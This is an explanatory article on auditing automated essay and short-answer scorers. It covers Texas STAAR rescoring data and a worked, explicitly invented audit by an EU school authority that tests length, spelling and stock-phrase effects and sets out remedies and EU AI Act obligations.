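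That doesn't mean the engine is more accurate than people, because people score the harder answers. Nearly six in ten of the answers people scored in 2024 were sent to them because the engine was unlikely to match a human mark. On such essays, two human raters gave the same mark 12 percentage points less often than on randomly selected ones. A second reading would therefore change more of these marks, whether a person or the engine had given them.

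The 58% also depends on which answers the districts sent in. This table divides the 13,300 increases by three possible mixes of requests:

| Requests about engine marks | Engine marks that went up | Human marks that went up |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 16% | 35% |
| 58% | 21% | 21% |
| 45% | 27% | 16% |

The engine looks better than the raters in the top row and worse in the bottom row. The 58% is compatible with both rows if the actual mix is unknown.

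Chance would also raise many scores, because a review can raise a score but never lower it. On the random sample from 2024, the engine and the raters gave the same total for ideas on 54% of essays, averaged over the grades. If the remaining differences went equally in both directions, a human rescore would raise the ideas mark on about 23% of essays picked at random. The actual share in 2026 was 21%, so ordinary disagreement could produce this many increases even if the engine had no bias. The comparison is rough because some requests may be for short answers, on which marks agree more often, and districts presumably choose answers that look underrated.

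The requests also come from an unusual selection of students. The state charges $50 when a score stays the same. Dallas sent in 5,420 tests in 2025 and 35% of the scores rose, so it would owe about $176,000 for the rest. A principal there doubted that parents at his school, most of whom have low incomes, would risk $50 themselves. The selection changed again before spring 2026. Since December 2025, the state has automatically rescored essays by students within one point of the next performance level (Texas Education Agency, 2026). This may be one reason the share of successful requests fell. Another may be that districts became less selective as they sent in more tests.

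State officials emphasise how few marks change. According to San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026), reviews changed the marks on less than 0.5% of all open-ended answers on the reading tests, which more than 3.2 million students took. This is not an error rate either, because there was only about one request for every 50 students and nobody rescored the other answers for this purpose.

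In 2025, about 70% of the third-grade tests that Texas districts submitted for rescoring received higher scores. In Dallas, 85% of roughly 450 tests did, and nearly 40% gained at least four points out of ten. Careful selection by the districts could explain part of this, but the gains are too large to dismiss as ordinary disagreement and suggest a systematic problem in the engine, the fixed rules or the original human scoring. The rules are one possible source, because an essay wrongly given an automatic zero could gain several points on rescoring. To check this, the state would need to publish how each essay got its original score.

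Some districts used the rescoring results in court, but the Fifteenth Court of Appeals ruled against them in *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025). Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that rescoring shows whether the engine and a person agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right,'" according to the News-Journal. That is true of a single answer with two different marks, but with many answers, one can test whether the disagreements correlate with length or spelling.

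### Finding a proxy in a random sample

Texas already has most of the data for such a test. In spring 2024, people marked 291,526 randomly selected essays without seeing the engine's marks, and two people were due to read each one. A computer could count the words and misspellings in each essay.

The simplest analysis would group the essays by length and compare the engine's average mark with the human average in each group. If the engine's average was higher than the human one for long essays and lower for short ones, the engine would be rewarding length more than the raters did. But this analysis can miss a proxy. The invented scorer for the argument test would pass it when fitted to ideal raters, because its errors were unrelated to length, even though padding raised its marks.

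The use of length as a proxy for skill can be detected only by comparing essays of different lengths that show equal skill. The two human readings would help because they allow a correction for rater inconsistency. Several ratings of a smaller sample would be better.

Spelling needs an extra step because it can influence the raters' marks for ideas as well. The state could correct the spelling in a random sample of essays and have raters mark the corrected versions for ideas only. If the engine gave the original essays lower ideas marks than these raters did, and the gap grew with the number of misspellings, the engine would be deducting for spelling in the ideas mark. Misspellings could not have affected these raters' marks because the raters would not have seen any. Length might still raise both the raters' and the engine's marks, and testing for that requires essays that someone has deliberately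 shortened or padded.

### A spelling rule on the same tests

Texas has documented a more obvious scoring problem on questions that the engine doesn't score. Some reading questions ask for only a number, a word or a phrase. In September 2026, the state gave about 27,200 students additional credit after content experts reviewed these answers (The Gilmer Mirror, *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve*, 2026). An agency spokesperson explained that some answers don't fit the original scoring rules. If the right answer was "first", for example, the experts might accept "ferst".

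A rule that rejects "ferst" introduces construct-irrelevant variance if the question is meant to test whether the student understood the passage. But the spokesperson's example doesn't show how many of the 27,200 students had lost credit because of spelling. The corrections raised the ratings of nine schools and five districts.

This review produced better evidence than the requests did, because it covered more than 1.6 million exams and didn't depend on anyone asking for it. It raised about 1.7% of the scores but could not lower any, so that figure leaves out any answers that got too much credit. The fault was also easier to correct than a proxy in a trained model would be, because someone can add "ferst" to a list of accepted answers. In a trained model, the effect of spelling on an essay mark may be spread over many features.

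### Has teaching changed?

The clearest change in Texas is that districts request rescoring more often. Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, told Menchaca that such requests had been rare before. She attributed the increase to superintendents talking to one another and to media coverage. The increase is evidence that schools pay attention to how the state scores its tests, but not that teachers have changed their lessons.

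Guidance for teachers doesn't show this either. *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*, from ESC Region 13, a regional centre that supports schools, told educators that the engine was about as reliable as human scorers and that the early zeros were appropriate because students had gone off topic or not answered the question. Teachers who believed this would have a reason to teach students to answer the question, not to pad their essays.

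Factors other than automated scoring could explain the evidence from other programs, such as the uneven improvement of students who used Criterion and the memorised passages in GRE essays. Perelman's argument that coaching companies teach students to exploit a scorer's weaknesses is plausible, but it remains a prediction for Texas classrooms.

Texas is an unusually good place to test whether teachers and students adapt to the engine. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) specifies that people score every answer on the Spanish versions of the tests. Researchers could compare English and Spanish essays from the same grades before and after December 2023, and have raters score samples from all the years without knowing the dates. If the English essays became longer or used more stock phrases while the Spanish ones did not, and the ideas in the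 English essays did not improve, teachers or students had probably adapted to the engine. If both changed equally, the result would be less clear, because schools may teach the same habits for both tests. The sample essays in the state's scoring guides can't replace such a study, because they are meant to illustrate each score, not to represent typical student writing.

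## A complete audit, step by step

Texas published agreement statistics, Walsh and Ivan edited answers, and ETS compared groups of test takers. A developer has to combine such checks, as in the following invented example. Suppose a school authority in an EU country tests 13-year-olds on heat with six questions, each asking for a short written explanation. The authority has fine-tuned a language model on 3,000 human-rated answers. The model marks each new answer from 0 to 4, and the total out of 24 counts towards the student's science grade.

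In one question, students explain why a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one after both have been in the same room overnight. A full answer has four steps, worth a point each: both spoons are at room temperature, heat moves from the hand into the spoon, metal carries it away faster than wood, and so the skin cools more. Mia writes, "the metal takes heat out of your hand qwicker than wood so your hand gets colder", which earns 3 points. Tom writes, "Heat always flows from hot to cold until both objects are at the same temperature." This is true, but he doesn't mention the hand or the spoons.

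### The construct and five factors

The authority defines the construct as the ability to explain a familiar effect of heat by giving its correct causes and connecting them to the situation in the question. For each of five factors, it then decides how the factor relates to this definition and which claim in the validity argument would fail if the scorer treated the factor wrongly.

| Factor | Status | Reason | Claim at risk |
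|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Irrelevant | Repeating a step explains nothing more | Marks differ because skill differs |
| Spelling | Irrelevant if the word is recognisable | "Qwicker" leaves the cause clear | Each answer gets the mark the rubric requires |
| Vocabulary | Disputed | Students should learn "conductor", but "lets heat through" gives the same cause | Marks differ because skill differs |
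| Stock phrases | Disputed | A memorised law is correct science but may not explain this case | Marks predict how well students explain things in later lessons |
| Topic | Relevant | An explanation of rust doesn't explain the cold spoon | Each answer gets the mark the rubric requires |

The authority has to settle the disputed cases before testing, because afterwards it could choose whichever interpretation suited the results. Its science teachers decide that everyday wording earns as much credit as the technical term, and that stating a general law earns a point only if the student applies it to the objects in the question. The rubric that raters used for the 3,000 training answers didn't cover either case.

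### Limits before results

There is no standard limit. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues, 2021) explains that an acceptable limit depends on the construct, the use of the scores and the harm that wrong decisions could do, so developers have to justify the one they choose. The authority bases its limit on the effect on a student's total. If an irrelevant change added 0.10 to every answer's score, the total would rise by 0.6, less than one mark out of 24. The authority therefore requires the whole 90% interval for the average change to lie within 0.10 of zero.

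This limit determines the sample sizes. If the individual changes have a standard deviation of about 0.5, the interval will extend 0.03 either side of the average with 600 answers (1.645 × 0.5/√600) and 0.07 with 150. The authority chooses 600 answers for edits that a computer can make and 150 for edits that a person must make. Like Walsh and Ivan, it draws the answers from every question and every part of the scale.

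It sets a minimum QWK of 0.75 for agreement with raters. Because QWK can be high even when few marks match exactly, it also adopts a threshold for exact matches similar to one listed in *Establishing Standards of Best Practice in Automated Scoring* (Wood, Yao and colleagues, 2021).

### The checks, cheapest first

The authority first computes statistics on 1,200 new answers that two raters have already marked. It then tests the scorer on answers edited by computer, and after that on answers edited by hand. If the scorer agreed too little with the raters, the authority could stop before paying anyone to edit answers.

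| Check | Answers | Limit set in advance | Invented result |
|---|---|---|---|
| QWK with a rater | 1,200 | At least 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Exact matches with a rater | 1,200 | At most 5 points below two raters | 65% (two raters: 68%) |
| Question restated at the end | 600 | Within ±0.10 | +0.01 (−0.02 to 0.04) |
| One word in ten misspelled | 600 | Within ±0.10 | −0.05 (−0.08 to −0.02) |
| Tom's sentence added | 600 | Within ±0.10 | +0.42 (0.38 to 0.46) |
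| Answer paired with another question | 600 | Average mark of 0.5 or less | 0.3 |
| Technical terms put into everyday words | 150 | Within ±0.10 | −0.04 (−0.09 to 0.01) |
| One correct step deleted | 150 | Fall of at least 0.7 | −0.84 (−0.90 to −0.78) |

Only the stock sentence fails. A student who added it to all six answers could expect about 2.5 extra marks out of 24. Restating the question adds about as many words but doesn't change the mark, so the gain comes from the sentence itself, not its length.

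The authority also calculates the correlation between marks and the number of words. It set no limit for this, because better explanations may need more words, but it planned to investigate anything above 0.5. The correlation is 0.65.

### Long answers score higher, but padding does nothing

The correlation suggests that the scorer relies on length, but the padding result suggests that it doesn't. Both results can be correct because the correlation compares different students' answers, while the padding check compares two versions of the same answer.

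*Penalizing Length* (2025), a study of programs that rate translations, defines length bias as the average gap between a program's score and the true quality of texts of a given length. To check for this bias in automated scoring, the authority therefore has to compare short and long answers of equal quality.

Two people list the correct steps in each of the 1,200 answers without seeing any marks. The authority then divides the answers into a shorter and a longer half (again, the numbers are invented):

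| Correct steps | Short answers | Their average mark | Long answers | Their average mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0.2 | 40 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 220 | 1.0 | 80 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 120 | 2.0 | 160 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 50 | 2.9 | 190 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 10 | 3.7 | 130 | 3.8 |
| All | 600 | 1.14 | 600 | 2.47 |

Long answers score 1.33 marks higher than short answers overall, but only 0.06 higher on average when both have the same number of steps. Nearly all of the difference arises because students who give more steps write more. The remaining 0.06 may come from steps that the two people missed, not from bias.

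The scorer might still reward length, even though the padding didn't reveal it. If weak students in the training data often restated the question, the scorer could have learned to deduct marks for that, and the deduction could have cancelled a reward for the extra words. To test this, editors shorten 150 long answers by about a third while keeping every step. The average mark changes by −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.03), within the limit. The authority can now conclude that length itself has little effect on marks, at least for answers of ordinary length, though it hasn't tested a 300-word answer.

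If the shortened answers had lost 0.30 marks, the authority would have had to fail the scorer on length. The padding check would then have been too narrow, because it tried only one kind of extra text.

Some conflicts of this kind can't be resolved. If a question asks whether a town should build a dam, experts may disagree about what counts as a separate step, and any cut may remove something of value. The authority would then know that restating the question earns no marks and that long answers get higher marks, but not whether students gain by elaborating without adding substance. It should report this as unknown. A word limit would reduce any such advantage but wouldn't show whether it exists.

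### Fixing the stock-sentence problem

Before choosing a remedy, the authority checks whether raters reward the sentence too. Raters mark 150 answers, some seeing the original and others the version with Tom's sentence. The sentence raises their marks by 0.30 under the old rubric, but by only 0.04 under a new rubric that requires students to apply the law. The scorer probably learned most of the fault from the raters.

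New ratings would address that part. If two raters each spend a minute on every one of the 3,000 training answers, the work takes 100 hours in total. If the retrained scorer lost the raters' old preference and nothing else changed, the effect of the sentence would fall from 0.42 to about 0.16 (0.42 − 0.30 + 0.04). That would still exceed the limit, because good students use the sentence more often than weak ones and it therefore helps to predict even fair ratings.

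There is little evidence for this remedy. Wood and colleagues quote warnings about inconsistent and biased ratings, but these don't measure what re-rating achieves. The nearest measurement comes from Amorim and colleagues, whose network agreed more closely with careful ratings after they removed suspect ratings from its training data.

The authority can also choose training answers so that the proxy doesn't correlate with quality. For length, it would select equal numbers of short and long answers at every mark. In the invented regression for the argument test, length gets no weight if it doesn't correlate with skill and the raters are unbiased. For the stock sentence, the authority would need to select answers so that the same share contain it at every mark.

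Such balancing can waste a lot of data. Only 10 of the 140 four-step answers in the table are short, so balancing them by discarding long ones would leave 20. The scorer may also agree less well with raters on ordinary answers, where the proxy helped prediction. *LBR* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, describes a similar proposal to sample training texts for a more even spread of lengths. That proposal concerned length bias in generated text, and how well it would work for scoring is unknown.

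The authority could instead add edited copies to the training data. It would put Tom's sentence into a few hundred answers and keep their original marks, so that the scorer learns that the sentence alone earns nothing. This takes little more than computing time and someone to read a sample of the copies. If an edit ought to change the mark, people have to decide by how much. *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020) describes an experiment on essays that set the new marks by subtracting the average deduction human raters had made for each edit. Training on the copies improved the results only slightly.

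Edited copies worked much better for medical short answers. In *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems*, Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied a program that compares each new answer with human-marked answers and copies the mark of the most similar one. They generated three kinds of undeserving answer and added them to the training data, labelled as incorrect. In another experiment, they left the kind being tested out of the training data. The table shows the share of these answers that the program wrongly accepted.

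| Undeserving answer | Before | All three kinds in training | This kind left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words copied from the question | 6.1% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| Summary of the patient's case | 18.9% | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| Correct and incorrect answers listed together | 43.5% | 4.1% | 6.7% |

Accuracy on real answers stayed high. The last column matters most to the authority because students will invent sentences it hasn't thought of. Training on other tricks helped against two of the three kinds, but not copied words. The authority should therefore collect many stock sentences, perhaps by asking older students to write some, and keep half of them for testing. It must also check that a student who writes "heat flows from hot to cold, so it leaves my hand" still gets the point, since the scorer might learn to ignore the law wherever it appears.

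The quickest remedy for a regression scorer is to remove a feature by setting its weight to zero, or to cap it by limiting how many points it can add. Other features may then act as proxies for it, as organisation and development did for length in the NAEP study. A fine-tuned model has no separate feature to remove. The authority could delete known stock sentences before scoring, but students who go on to apply those sentences would also lose credit. Penalties are no more reliable; *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) reports that subtracting a length penalty in chatbot training shortened responses only to a limited extent.

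The last option is to send doubtful answers to people. *CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) presents an LLM grader that does this when its confidence is low. Such models are often overconfident, which means they are right less often than their probabilities imply. Developers can correct this by dividing the model's internal scores by a number greater than 1 before converting them to probabilities. For example, if the scores for two possible marks are 4 and 0, the usual formula gives the higher-scoring mark a probability of e⁴/(e⁴ + e⁰), or 98%. Dividing both scores by 2 first lowers this to 88%. Developers choose the number that makes the model's confidence match its accuracy on answers people have already marked.

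On three collections of short answers, one from elementary science, the grader scored 35 to 65% of the answers with a QWK of at least 0.80 and left the rest to people. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly studied confidence estimates for LLM graders.

Low confidence would be a poor way to find answers that get undeserved credit for a stock sentence, because the scorer has learned that the sentence goes with good answers and may be more confident when it is present. A rule that sends every answer with a known stock sentence to a person would work better. If the authority marks 60,000 answers a year and the rule flags 10% of them, reading the flagged answers takes 100 hours a year, as long as re-rating the training data once. The people who read them also have to mark correctly. *Balancing Cost and Quality* (2022) assumes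 in its referral method that trained graders make no errors, but under the old rubric the authority's raters would have given most of the undeserved credit themselves.

The authority should therefore start with the rubric and new ratings, then add edited copies. Until the retrained scorer passes, people should score any answers that contain known stock sentences. The authority has to repeat all the checks after retraining, because fixing one fault can cause another.

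### What to record and when to repeat the audit

The authority should keep the construct statement, the reasons for its decisions on disputed factors, the limits and the date it set them, the failed results, and the questions it couldn't settle. For an LLM scorer, it should also keep the details of the model, prompt and fine-tuning that Casabianca and colleagues ask for. With this record and the edited answers, another team could repeat the audit.

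A new question needs new ratings and edits, even if it is also about heat. Raikote and colleagues warn that graders lose accuracy on questions and rubrics that differ from their training data. Casabianca and colleagues add that fine-tuning a model for one task can make it worse at another.

New groups of students need their own check too. Suppose only 150 of the 1,200 answers came from students who speak another language at home, and the differences between machine and human marks on those answers have a standard deviation of 0.75. The authority knows this group's average difference only to within about 0.12. If many more such students join the test, the authority should collect more of their answers and test the machine on the misspellings they actually make.

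Changing the underlying model can alter any of the results. It can even reverse a length bias, as the contrast between larger LLMs and the small ones that Nguyen and colleagues tested suggests. The authority can easily rerun its saved computer edits on the new model, but it has to replace any edited answers that it used for training. McCaffrey and colleagues accept that the criteria for a modified procedure may differ from those for a new one, so a minor update may not need every manual check.

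Between audits, the authority could have people mark 200 random answers a month without seeing the machine's marks. This would detect a shift of more than about 0.10 in the average difference between human and machine marks. It wouldn't reveal a trick that only a few students use, so the authority should also count the answers that contain known stock sentences. If the share of such answers rises from 3% to 12% within a year, students have probably been learning the sentences.

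### Professional guidance and EU law

Professional guidance on automated scoring leaves much to judgement. McCaffrey and colleagues say that developers shouldn't treat the practices in their paper as a simple checklist. Wood and colleagues condense 16 sources into ten standards, including one that developers should describe a scorer openly enough for others to judge whether it covers the construct.

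EU law will impose binding duties on the invented authority. The AI Act classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain which systems this covers. A program that marks work counting towards a final grade is high-risk, even if it only proposes the grade. A program that gives feedback on practice work is high-risk only if teachers also use its output to decide grades. The guidelines exempt a calculator that only averages existing marks. They treat placement tests as high-risk under a separate heading, which would probably cover the college program that sent Ana to an extra writing course.

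The duties for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). A scorer already in use in December 2027 is covered only if its design changes significantly after that. Replacing the underlying model might well count as such a change, but it is less clear whether retraining on new ratings would. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

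Developers of high-risk AI systems must have practices to detect, prevent and correct bias. The same regulation lets more developers and users of AI process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. That could make it easier to compare groups of students in Europe, as ETS does in the United States.

From December 2027, some users of high-risk systems will also have to assess the systems' effects on people's rights. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a European Commission method for EU-funded AI researchers. The method rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on four levels and doesn't average across rights. The authority should likewise judge each of its checks separately, since a QWK of 0.81 doesn't make up for the marks students can gain with a memorised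 sentence.

Developers who follow official European standards can presume they meet the corresponding requirements, but most of these standards don't exist yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one as published, on quality management, so for now the authority has to justify the limits it sets.
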